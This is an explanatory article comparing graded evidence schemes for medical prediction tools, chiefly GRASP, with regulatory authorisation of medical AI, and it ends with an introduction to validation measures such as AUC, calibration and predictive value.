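# Graded evidence schemes for medical AI compared with regulatory approval

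## What a grade of evidence is, and what approval decides

A graded evidence scheme is a set of rules for ranking medical tools by the kind and amount of published evidence about them. A tool ranks low if its developers have only checked its accuracy on stored patient records, and high if hospitals already use it and researchers have shown that it improves patient outcomes there. Regulatory approval is permission to sell a tool for a stated use, granted by a public authority or a body that the law empowers. Both are based on studies of the tool, which is why people sometimes describe grading as an alternative to approval.

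"Approval" is a loose word for this permission. American law distinguishes clearance from approval, and makers who sell in Europe need a CE mark. "Authorisation" is the general term for all three.

### The tools

Medical AI includes clinical scores as well as machine learning. *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego, 2019) introduced a scheme called GRASP for tools ranging from clinical rules that a doctor works out by hand to the most sophisticated machine-learning algorithms. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a review of why so few such tools reach patients, defines predictive AI almost as broadly. Its examples include a simple points score that helps doctors decide who should take blood thinners. The broad definition makes sense because a doctor relies on a points score and a neural network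 for the same thing, an estimate about one patient, and either estimate can be wrong.

An image reader analyses a scan. One example is software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT images and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. A commercial product of this sort cut the wait for each positive case from 16 minutes to 12 in the United States, according to van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2021), in *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?*

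A risk predictor turns facts about a patient into a probability. QRISK3, a calculator for British general practice, estimates an adult's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, which the doctor and patient can then use to decide about preventive treatment. A language-model assistant works with ordinary prose. For example, a doctor might paste in a patient's notes and ask which treatments to consider.

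Some kinds of medical AI are harder to test than others. Experts can usually determine whether a CT scan shows a bleed. A predicted risk of 12% can't be checked against one person's outcome, so researchers have to compare predictions with outcomes across a large group over years. A language-model assistant may word its answer differently each time, and several answers may be acceptable. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was still asking the public how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries by September, and that none of them used generative AI or a language model. Any language-model assistant used in an American clinic at that point therefore lacked device authorisation,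 whether or not it was required.

### Three decisions

Someone has to decide whether a maker may sell a tool, and someone ought to judge whether it works and helps patients. Each hospital or insurer has to decide whether to use it or pay for it. Different people make these decisions, using different evidence.

Regulators decide whether a product may be sold. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that the FDA and Europe's notified bodies (organisations with legal authority to check devices) assess software for risk of harm, and leave its value and efficacy to vendors and their customers. That probably draws the line a little too sharply, since the FDA says its task is to assure that devices are effective as well as safe. But here effectiveness is judged for the intended use, meaning the task, patients, users and setting that the maker has named. Software sold to find bleeds on CT scans can find them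 without improving any patient's outcome, perhaps because the radiologist would have caught the same bleeds a few minutes later.

The upper levels of an evidence grade depend on whether patients do fare better. A maker applies for authorisation, whereas researchers grade a tool without an application, by collecting and reading its published studies. The grade has no legal force. A regulator decides before the tool goes on sale, while the highest GRASP grades require measured effects from routine care, which are available only once hospitals are using the tool. So a product can be legal to sell and still rank low. A tool can also rank high without needing authorisation. The Ottawa knee rule, a five-item checklist for deciding which emergency patients need an X-ray, holds GRASP's top grade, and a paper checklist doesn't require device authorisation.

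Whether a tool is worth adopting depends on the hospital. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that efficacy is partly local, because patients, scanner brands and working routines differ between hospitals. A bleed detector may help a lot where scans wait overnight for a reader, but very little where a radiologist is always on duty. Price also matters. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on treatments and technologies. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* is a voluntary guide for people who evaluate and buy digital tools, and it covers economic impact as well as performance. A regulator deciding about safety would have no particular reason to consider economic impact.

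Computer-aided detection for mammography, software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, is the standard example of what can go wrong when these decisions are treated as one. US payers agreed to reimburse it in 2002, and sales rose quickly. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report that studies in 2007 and 2015 then found that the software did not improve detection rates in practice. It had been sold and reimbursed for years before there was good evidence on whether it helped, and payers no longer reimburse it separately. In 2020, American public insurance similarly began extra payments for AI that spots blocked brain arteries and alerts the stroke team, while the evidence that patients ended up less disabled was still preliminary.

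### Terms for reading the evidence

Most studies of these tools report sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a bleed detector reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that it flags, so if it flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of clear scans that it does not flag, so if it leaves 810 of the 900 unflagged, its specificity is also 90%. Even so, half of the 180 flags the radiologist gets are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same software produces 9 correct flags and 99 false ones.

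Improving one measure usually worsens the other. Many tools produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a warning. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The acceptable balance therefore depends on the tool's purpose. Khalifa and colleagues note that clinicians accept the Ottawa knee rule only because its sensitivity is very close to 100%, since a missed fracture means sending an injured person home. For the LACE index, which picks out patients likely to return to hospital within 30 days, they accept a sensitivity of about 70%, because the aim is to find people who might benefit from extra help.

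Study designs differ in when the data are collected and in who decides which patients get the tool. A retrospective study uses records that already exist. A prospective study starts with a plan and collects data on patients as they arrive. Retrospective work is quick and cheap, but it usually cannot show how clinicians would respond to the tool. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a retrospective study from a German university hospital, where researchers used old chest X-rays to simulate what would happen if AI put the urgent ones first. In the simulation, reporting time for critical findings fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50. No radiologist had worked from the reordered list, so the figure is an estimate of what the software might do.

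In an observational study, researchers record what happens without controlling who gets the tool. They might compare deaths in the year before and the year after a hospital switches on a sepsis alert. If deaths fall, the alert may be the cause, but so may a new intensive care team or a milder winter. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the tool to patients, wards or clinics at random. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in outcomes probably comes from the tool. Randomised trials are always prospective, while observational studies can be prospective or retrospective.

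Evidence schemes generally rank randomised trials above observational studies, and those above expert opinion. GRASP borrowed this order from GRADE, a widely adopted system for rating the evidence behind treatment recommendations. The order is a rule of thumb, and GRADE lowers the rating of trials with defects such as imprecise or inconsistent results. Si and colleagues argue that randomised trials of predictive AI may be infeasible, or may miss some of a tool's effects on a clinic. They also see value in before-and-after comparisons.

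### Why grading arose

The most obvious reason is the number of tools. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024. That total is partly extrapolated. The estimate for 1995 to 2020, based directly on a random sample of the literature, is about 148,000, and a doctor who read ten of those articles every day would need about forty years to finish. Much of that reading would also be wasted. Of the 109 articles in the sample that used regression, the traditional statistical method, only 37 presented the final model, and other people can hardly test a model without it.

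Clinicians encounter fewer tools at the bedside, but still many. Khalifa and colleagues counted 426 calculators and similar tools on MDCalc, a reference website for doctors that had no system for grading them. Doctors had traditionally chosen tools based on personal impressions and what they happened to have come across. Guideline writers had established methods for weighing evidence about treatments, but nothing comparable for predictive tools. Existing checklists for prediction studies covered only accuracy before use.

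Researchers also rarely study a tool's effects in practice. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up the same 109 regression articles. Later studies had tested the models from 18 of them on new patients (external validation), and only one article had a model with a published study of how using it affected care. The team also wrote to the developers. Of the 34 who replied, 17 said that clinicians had used their model in practice. Four of those 17 models had been externally validated after publication, and none had a published study of its effects.

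The survey is small, and developers with a success to report may have been more likely to answer, so the share of models in use could easily be below half. Regression models published in journals also differ from the image-reading software that companies sell. And the lack of a study doesn't prove that a model does harm. Still, the results suggest that testing does not normally come before use.

Some software never goes before a regulator. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which gives the agency's reading of the law, says that a program is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis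 for those recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on the software. Software that reads medical images does not meet the first condition, but a calculator of ten-year heart risk may well meet all four. Si and colleagues suggest that the same calculator could be exempt in the United States, fall into the lowest risk class in Great Britain, and need at least the next class up in the European Union.

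The last of the FDA's conditions assumes that a professional can look at how developers built and validated a program and judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. But most clinicians lack the time and experience to evaluate such tools, according to *Grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools for paediatric head injury*, a paper that applies GRASP to rules for children's head injuries. If so, the exemption relies on an appraisal that most clinicians cannot carry out, and a published grade is one way to do it for them.

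### Three senses of "alternative"

Regulators do not approve exempt software or paper rules, so a grade may be the only outside check on them. GRASP can grade them because its rules apply whether or not a tool is legally a device. Khalifa and colleagues intended GRASP for experts who assign the grades and clinicians who consult them when choosing a tool or writing a guideline, but neither group can keep a product off the market.

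A grade can also be a second check on tools that regulators have already allowed on the market. Van Leeuwen and colleagues grade studies of radiology software that has been cleared in the United States or CE-marked in Europe. They sort the studies by whether they deal with technical performance, diagnosis, treatment, patient outcomes or costs to society. NICE's framework is also a second check, designed for use alongside regulation, which a separate agency handles in Britain. NICE tells companies that meeting its standard does not amount to regulatory approval.

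None of these papers proposes that a good enough grade of evidence should replace the regulator's permission. The closest proposal would make grading part of the approval process. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for European regulators that would set how much clinical testing a device needs before approval, with extensive investigations for high scorers and less for the rest. Lunde (2026), a severe critic of the present system, found that researchers had evaluated only 3 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices on outcomes such as death or readmission, and concluded that FDA clearance alone should no longer define readiness for use. That would still leave clearance in place, but add a demand for proof of benefit.

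## How the GRASP scheme assigns a grade, and how well it has been tested

A GRASP (Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools) grade consists of a letter and a number. The letter shows which phase a tool has reached on the way to routine care: C if researchers have tried it only on data, B if they have studied how it might work in a clinic, and A if clinicians use it and somebody has measured the effects. The number ranks the evidence within that phase. Khalifa and colleagues took the phases from Friedman and Wyatt, whose method evaluates health software before, during and after its introduction. They followed GRADE's order of study designs for the numbers in phase A.

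### From published studies to a grade

A grader first searches for all published research on the tool, starting with the paper that introduced it. The grader then looks for papers that cite that paper or mention the tool or its authors, and follows the references and citations of those papers. The grader excludes papers that don't report a validation, a use or an evaluation of the tool. For their first five tools, Khalifa and colleagues ran this search in four databases and kept 56 studies, in addition to the seven papers that introduced the tools.

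The grader then sorts the studies by phase. Phase C studies compare the tool's predictions with what happened to patients, who may come from the same source as the developers' patients (internal validation) or from another place, time or population (external validation). Phase B studies test whether clinicians can work with the tool (usability) or estimate how much good it would do if clinicians used it as designed (potential effect). Phase A studies measure the effects of a tool in use on patients' health, on safety or on the efficiency of care.

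Each phase has its own levels. Khalifa and colleagues revised the phase B levels soon after devising the scheme, so the table gives both versions.

| Phase | Grade | Evidence under the original rules | Evidence under the revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: after implementation | A1 | Experimental studies of the tool's effects, such as controlled trials | Same |
| | A2 | Observational studies of its effects | Same |
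| | A3 | Expert opinion or descriptive reports on its effects | Same |
| B: planning for implementation | B1 | Usability testing | Both potential effect and usability |
| | B2 | Estimated potential effect | Potential effect only |
| | B3 | No such grade | Usability only |
| C: before implementation | C1 | External validation more than once | Same |
| | C2 | External validation once | Same |
| | C3 | Internal validation only | Same |
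| | C0 | Internal validation inadequate or poorly reported | Same, or no internal validation at all |

A study at some level is not enough if its results were unfavourable, so the grader also records a direction for the evidence at each level. The direction is positive if every study reached a favourable conclusion, negative if every study reached an unfavourable or equivocal one, and mixed otherwise. Graders use the researchers' conclusions rather than pooling the measurements. Khalifa and colleagues thought the studies differed too much in design, patients and outcomes for pooling to make sense, and they accept that relying on conclusions makes this part of the grade somewhat subjective.

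Mixed evidence needs a further step, which *Validating and Updating GRASP* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego, 2019) describes in full. The grader checks whether each study tested the tool under the conditions its developers intended, with the same task, outcome, users, setting and type of patient. The grader also judges the study's quality by its size, data collection, methods, and the credibility of its authors and their institution. Studies that pass both checks form the top class, those that pass one form the middle class, and those that pass neither form the bottom class. A single study in the top class outweighs any number of conflicting studies in the lower classes. If studies in the same class disagree, the grader follows the larger group. If the groups are equal, the grader turns to any studies in the other classes, and if there are none, to the actual measurements.

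Putting quality before quantity is sensible, but the count that follows is crude. Suppose a tool cuts unnecessary scans by 10%, and five hospitals each run a trial too small to detect that difference. Most of the trials will probably find no clear effect. Because equivocal results count as negative, most of the evidence would then count against the tool, even though the five trials combined might have shown the benefit.

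The final grade is the highest phase, and the highest level within it, supported by positive evidence or by mixed evidence resolved in the tool's favour. In effect, the grader starts at A1 and works down until the evidence meets this standard. A tool doesn't have to pass the lower phases first, and the grade doesn't show unfavourable evidence from higher up. That evidence goes into a detailed report, which also lists the tool's intended users, the organisations that endorse it and the sizes of the effects researchers found.

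### Five tools graded in 2019

Khalifa and colleagues tried out the rules on five tools drawn at random from 107 eligible ones on the MDCalc website. None of the five is a machine learning tool in the usual sense, but they illustrate well how the rules work.

The LACE index predicts readmission or death from the length of the hospital stay, whether the admission was an emergency, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Researchers validated it on 26,045 patients in Toronto and 59,652 in Alberta, with good results. It did poorly in 507 elderly patients in Britain and in 253 American patients with heart failure. Two more teams found it worked, but no better than tools of their own. The two unfavourable studies were small and covered narrower groups of patients than the index was built for, so the mixed evidence counted as positive under GRASP. Nobody had published anything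 on the index's usability or effects, and its grade was C1.

Wells' criteria help emergency doctors judge whether a patient has a clot in the lung. Several teams had validated them, and one hospital's emergency staff had tested them inside the electronic record system and liked them. Their grade, A2, requires only one observational study with a good result. It comes from a before-and-after study in which doctors ordered fewer inappropriate scans once the criteria were in use.

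The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) also got A2, though its evidence was less consistent. It uses signs such as pulse and blood pressure to identify hospital patients whose condition is getting worse. One before-and-after study failed to show that it made patients safer, and three later ones reported improvements, though not the same ones. The longest, which covered eight years, found fewer cardiac arrests and lower hospital mortality among patients admitted to intensive care. Another found mainly that staff recorded vital signs more often. GRASP counts each of the three as one favourable conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues found nothing on the score's usability or potential effect, so MEWS reached phase A with no phase B evidence.

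The Ottawa knee rule got A1, the top grade, based on two non-randomised controlled trials, which GRASP allows. The first covered 3,907 patients and compared periods before and after doctors started to use the rule, with other hospitals as concurrent controls. Doctors ordered fewer X-rays, patients waited less and costs fell, without missed fractures or dissatisfied patients. The second trial also found fewer X-rays and lower costs. These results show improved efficiency, but neither trial showed that patients' knees healed better, so an A1 grade does not necessarily mean better health.

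The Centor score is harder to grade because studies of its effect in practice disagree. It estimates the chance that an adult's sore throat is a streptococcal infection, which matters because antibiotics help against bacteria but not viruses. All the validation studies favoured it. Researchers had also watched ten primary care clinicians, and then another eight, use it in an electronic record, and reported that the clinicians found it easy and useful. Five studies examined its effect in practice. One randomised trial in Canada found 22% less antibiotic prescribing, but the other four studies, three of them randomised trials, found no reduction. This mixed evidence was judged to be against the tool in phase A, so its grade dropped to the next level with positive support, which under the original rules was B1, for usability.

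A tool that had passed the same usability tests but that no clinic had used would also get B1. A hospital might reasonably run a trial of that tool, but before testing the Centor score, it would want to know why most earlier studies found no benefit. The detailed report has that information, but a doctor who sees only the grade can't tell whether a tool's trials were disappointing or never happened.

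Wells' criteria rank higher than the Centor score on the basis of a single before-and-after study, although researchers had tested the Centor score in practice more often and with stronger designs. The knee rule did well under rigorous testing, so such testing does not always lower a tool's grade. But weak designs produce false positives fairly easily, and in this scheme one favourable observational study is enough for an A2 grade unless a better study contradicts it.

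Khalifa and colleagues warn against reading the grades as a ranking. They call the grade a code, "not an ordinal quantity", and say that a hospital might prefer an A2 tool that made patients safer in two observational studies to an A1 tool that cut costs in one experiment. Their warning is fair, but a scale that runs from C0 to A1 is easy to read as a ranking.

### What the survey of experts changed

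In late 2018 Khalifa and colleagues invited 882 researchers who had published on predictive tools or decision support to comment on the scheme. Only 81 (9.2%) sent usable answers, and people with an interest in grading were probably more likely to reply. Their average agreement with the criteria was 4.35 out of 5, but most of the statements were ones that few researchers would reject, such as that one should consider evidence on a tool's usability.

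The exception was a statement that usability evidence should rank above evidence of potential effect, as it did in the original rules. The average answer was 2.97, almost exactly neutral. In written comments, however, 43 respondents suggested that potential effect should rank higher, according to the summary of a doctoral thesis on the scheme, *Developing an evidence-based framework for grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools*. They argued that a tool with a promising benefit is still worth having even if it is clumsier to use, while an easy tool is useless if it has no benefit.

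The revised rules put potential effect at B2 and usability at B3, and keep B1 for tools with evidence of both. It isn't obvious, though, which kind of evidence brings a tool closer to helping patients. Clinicians tend to abandon tools that are hard to use, and according to the paper that announced the change, such tools eventually fail however well they perform. Usability studies also observe real people, while potential effect can be calculated by assuming that everyone uses the tool correctly.

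The Centor score therefore fell from B1 to B3 without any new study of it. A reader who sees a published B1 needs to know which version of the rules the grader used, because B1 previously meant usability testing alone.

Respondents also wanted the scheme to take more account of study quality. A tool with large validation studies in the patients it is meant for can get the same C1 grade as one with only small studies in other patients. In response, Khalifa and colleagues added a "strength of evidence" label to help doctors distinguish such tools. It uses the same two questions as the procedure for mixed evidence. Evidence is strong if it comes from a good study under matching conditions, weak if it comes from a poor study under different conditions, and medium otherwise.

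The label appears in the detailed report but does not change the grade. It is also coarse, because "Medium" covers both a poor study in the right patients and an excellent study in the wrong ones, and the difference may matter a great deal to a doctor. The revised evidence summary also lists the number of researchers, the type of hospital and the journal's impact factor among the signs of quality. These reflect reputation and resources, which may go with careful work, but a grader who relies on them could rate a weak study from a famous hospital above a careful one from a small clinic.

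### Fourteen rules for children's head injuries

The five tools in the first paper did different jobs, so their grades could not help anyone choose between them. *Grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools for paediatric head injury* is a better test, because all 14 rules it covers are for deciding which children with a head injury need a CT scan. A scan exposes the child to radiation, but a missed brain injury can be fatal.

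PECARN, an American rule, got the highest grade, A2. It was the only one of the 14 with published studies of its effects in practice. Two observational studies found that doctors ordered fewer scans with no loss of safety, and a third concluded that some of the rule's risk factors had no major influence on doctors' decisions. CHALICE, from Britain, got B2 for its potential effect. Two economic studies in 2010 had predicted that it would lead to more scans, but four later ones concluded that it was a cost-effective way to reduce them. CATCH and NEXUS II, which other teams had validated several times, got C1, and the Palchak rule got C2. Three more rules had only internal validation and got C3. The remaining six got C0.

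The grades did not correlate with accuracy. The Da Dalt rule, from Italy, had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87% in the study that introduced it. That was the best combination of the 14 rules, but its grade was C0. PECARN had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59%.

| Rule | Grade | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients in development study | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
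| PECARN | A2 | 97% | 59% | 42,412 | 885 |
| CHALICE | B2 | 98% | 86% | 22,772 | 309 |
| CATCH | C1 | 98% | 50% | 3,866 | 319 |
| Da Dalt | C0 | 100% | 87% | 3,806 | 85 |

GRASP is right to be cautious about the Da Dalt rule. Developers can easily get excellent results on the patients they used to build a rule, and those results often get worse in new patients. The Da Dalt paper did not clearly report how it checked for this, and no later study has tested the rule. But GRASP also gave C0 to three rules whose developers had failed to find a combination of symptoms that reliably predicted brain injury. The grades would not help a hospital pick a neglected rule for further study, because a promising but incompletely reported rule gets the same grade as failed attempts.

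The grades did correlate very strongly with the number of studies on each rule. They also tended to be higher for rules with more citations, patients and authors, and for rules that had appeared in more prominent journals. The head injury paper takes these correlations as a sign that well-resourced, credible research produces better tools. That is probably partly right, since a rule built on 42,000 children deserves more trust than one built on 97, the smallest sample. But the number of studies was bound to rise with the grade, because under the scheme a tool can't reach C1 until several teams have studied it. Researchers also prefer to test rules they have heard of, so a little-known rule's grade may reflect how much attention it has had more than how well it works.

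### Whether two graders reach the same grade

A grading scheme is of little use if the grade depends on who assigns it. To test whether GRASP has this problem, Khalifa and colleagues trained two experienced researchers for four hours each and asked them to grade eight tools independently. Khalifa's team then compared the results with its own grades.

| Tool | What it predicts | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Khalifa and colleagues |
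|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa knee rule | Knee fracture | A1 | A2 | A1 |
| PECARN | Brain injury in children | A2 | A2 | A2 |
| CHALICE | Brain injury in children | B2 | B2 | B2 |
| Centor score | Streptococcal throat infection | B2 | B3 | B3 |
| LACE index | Readmission or death | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| Manuck score | Failure of a treatment to prevent preterm birth | C2 | C2 | C2 |
| Taylor model | Death in hospital from sepsis | C3 | C3 | C3 |
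| Dietrich rule | Brain injury in children | C0 | C0 | C0 |

The paper reports the agreement as Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two people rank things, where 1 means an identical order. Each researcher's correlation with Khalifa and colleagues was 0.994, and their correlation with each other was 0.988. Even so, the two researchers gave different grades to two of the eight tools.

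Both statements are correct, and they differ because of the choice of statistic and tools. Khalifa and colleagues had given each of the eight tools a different grade, spanning the whole scale, so almost any grader would put them in the right order. A grader who was one level too generous with every tool except the knee rule, which can't go any higher, would match Khalifa and colleagues on only one tool out of eight. The correlation would still be 0.994, because the only change in the order would be that PECARN tied with the knee rule. A statistic that can't distinguish seven matches from one is a poor measure of whether graders agree on grades. Using a rank correlation is also hard to reconcile with the statement that a grade is a code and not an ordinal quantity, since it treats grades as ordinal.

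The two researchers agreed on six of the eight tools (75%), but with so few tools the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. They agreed on all four tools in phase C, where grading is largely a matter of counting validation studies. They disagreed on two of the four tools with higher grades, which depend more on judgements about study design and potential effect. For the knee rule, the question was presumably whether trials without randomisation count as experiments or as observational studies. For the Centor score, one researcher credited a potential effect that the other did not accept.

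Khalifa and colleagues also gave the researchers a complete list of the published evidence on each tool, with the full text of every study. This isolated the grading rules but left the search for evidence untested. In ordinary use, two graders might find different studies, and missing one trial can move a tool from B to A.

GRADE is a useful comparison because it is older and better tested. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability for two raters working from impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the GRADE members. With GRADE it rose to 0.66 and 0.72. With four raters using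 GRADE, it was 0.84 among the students and 0.79 among the members.

A comparable measure for the two GRASP researchers is Cohen's kappa, which is the rate of exact agreement adjusted for matches expected by chance. Calculated from the grades in the table, it is about 0.71. GRASP may therefore be roughly as reliable as GRADE, which would be a respectable result, though a much more modest one than 0.99. The comparison is weak, because the raters did different tasks and eight tools is a very small sample. GRADE's raters arguably had the harder job, since they had to judge the quality of evidence, while much of a GRASP grade depends on what type of study exists. The GRADE study was also designed more informatively, because it measured how far people agreed without the system, a baseline the GRASP study lacked.

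### Whether grades change what people choose

Even a reliable grade might make no difference to the people who read it. *Evaluating the Impact of the Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools Framework* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego Luxan, 2020) tested this in a randomised experiment. Of the 3,282 professionals invited, all with a connection to emergency care or decision support, 194 (5.9%) completed it. Participants imagined that they ran a busy emergency department and chose the best of five head injury tools for children and the best of five for adults. They had GRASP's summary and detailed reports for one choice, and basic information and the papers in which developers had introduced the tools for the other. They could search the internet both times. The experiment randomised the order of the choices and which set of tools came with the grades.

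Participants chose correctly 88.1% of the time with GRASP, compared with 53.7% without it. Those who did not know head injury tools gained the most, improving from 36% to 85%, while those who did know them improved from 67% to about 90%. Participants also said that they guessed less and felt more confident with GRASP.

Khalifa and colleagues asked for the tool with the most validation in the literature or with use in clinical practice, so the correct answers were PECARN for children and either the Canadian CT Head Rule or the New Orleans Criteria for adults. But a GRASP grade is roughly a measure of validation and use. The group with GRASP summaries was therefore given the answer, while the other group had to work it out from papers written before most of the validation took place. This made a large difference between the groups almost certain. The experiment shows that busy professionals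 can read a GRASP summary and act on it, but not that they would choose tools that are better for their patients.

The study also compared GRASP with rather hasty choices. Half of the participants spent 2.2 minutes or less choosing without GRASP, which is hardly enough time to read one research paper, let alone five. The comparison is realistic if busy people choose tools this way, as they may well do. But it doesn't show whether grades would improve on the choices of a guideline committee that reads the evidence properly.

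The time it took for 90% of participants to finish fell from 12.4 minutes to 6.4. Times varied widely, partly because the survey software counted all the time a page stayed open, even when no one was looking at it, and the reduction was not statistically significant (P = .38). Khalifa and colleagues list greater efficiency among their conclusions, but this result does not support that claim.

Of the 122 participants who left comments, 108 found the summary useful. One who doubted its usefulness wrote that it "might be more helpful when the decision is less clear". This seems right, because each set contained one or two tools that were well ahead of the rest. Choosing between two C1 tools with different strengths would have been a harder test.

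In their first paper, Khalifa and colleagues remarked that GRASP could be thought of as a grade C3 technology, because nobody outside the project had yet tested it. By the same playful standard, the experiment would move it up to phase B, because it produced a usability score (72.5 out of 100) and an estimate of the scheme's effect in a simulated decision. Evidence for phase A would have to come from hospitals or guideline committees that used the grades for real decisions. It would also help if the evaluators had no part in designing the scheme, since Khalifa and Gallego co-wrote the original paper, the revision, the head injury grading and the experiment.

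### Machine-learning tools

Although GRASP is meant to cover machine learning too, its developers have tried it almost entirely on simple tools. Their four papers cover 26 different tools. The Taylor model, which predicts hospital deaths among emergency patients with sepsis, appears to be the only one that its developers presented as machine learning, and it is certainly the only one among the eight in the reliability study. It got C3, for internal validation alone. PECARN and CHALICE are borderline cases, because their developers found the risk factors with recursive partitioning, an algorithm that repeatedly splits patients into groups, but doctors end up using a short list of questions. None of the 26 tools reads medical images, although image readers are among the most important products regulators authorise.

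The only grade given to a machine-learning tool comes from the easiest part of the scale, where the grader didn't have to weigh mixed trials or judge whether a study matched the tool's intended use. The rules don't exclude neural networks, but nobody has shown that two graders would agree on the grade for one with a complicated evidence record.

GRASP is likely to be harder to apply to software that changes. The Ottawa knee rule is a fixed list of five items, so studies from different decades test the same thing. Khalifa and colleagues say that adjusting a tool to local conditions produces a new version, which needs a new evaluation. If graders applied that strictly to a model that its maker retrains every year, the model would keep losing its evidence and might never get beyond phase C. If they let the evidence carry over, the grade would describe software no longer in use. The published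 rules don't specify how large a change requires the grader to start again.

Researchers who review medical AI also seem to have made little use of GRASP. Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, reviewed 1,063 studies and wrote that no established hierarchy grades such studies by how well the models have been validated. That overlooks GRASP, whose phase C does nearly this, although it grades tools rather than single studies. They built their own six-step ladder, on which 679 studies had gone no further than developing a model, 332 had reached external validation or a test on later patients, and none had measured the effects of using a model. Under GRASP's rules, almost all of these models would be in phase C. The ladder's top step, above studies of effects, is regulatory clearance or documented routine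 use. GRASP gives no credit for clearance, so a cleared product could be at the top of the ladder and near the bottom of GRASP's scale.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of systems that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, also sorts its evidence into its own five levels, but says that a higher level does not by itself establish effectiveness or safety. The gap that GRASP was meant to fill remains. *Risk prediction models for diabetic foot ulcer development or amputation*, a review of earlier reviews, noted that GRADE did not yet have guidance on rating the certainty of risk prediction models, and relied mainly on the judgements of the reviews it summarised.

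The labour may be part of the reason. Graders search for and read the studies by hand, and every new trial can make a grade out of date. The head injury grades, for instance, rest on a literature search that ended in January 2019. Khalifa and colleagues recommended an online platform, software to help with the searching, and professional organisations to take responsibility for the grades. Without something like this, a doctor who looks up a GRASP grade has to check its date and look for newer studies.

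## Validation: how well predictions hold up in new patients

A GRASP grade in phase C mostly reflects how often researchers have validated a tool, meaning that they compared its predictions with what happened to patients. It doesn't show how accurate the tool was, beyond whether the researchers considered the results favourable.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to separate patients who have a condition, or will get it, from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c statistic. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 30 and 8, and three without it score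 20, 5 and 2, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Since the AUC depends only on the ranking, a model can have a good AUC and still get the risks badly wrong. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. Of the patients who get a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should turn out to have the condition. Researchers check this with a plot, and often summarise it with an equation:

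log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds that the model predicted)

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and the intercept, a, is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. To check whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, researchers fix the slope at 1 and estimate a, which should be 0.

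The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the model can't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

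Calibration matters most when doctors act on a particular level of risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of a biopsy for patients whose risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. A model that overestimates risk would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. They also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In records of 317,292 British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, which didn't reveal that its calibration was getting worse. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%.

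### The effect of prevalence

As with the bleed detector described earlier, the rarer a condition is, the more of a tool's alerts are false. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

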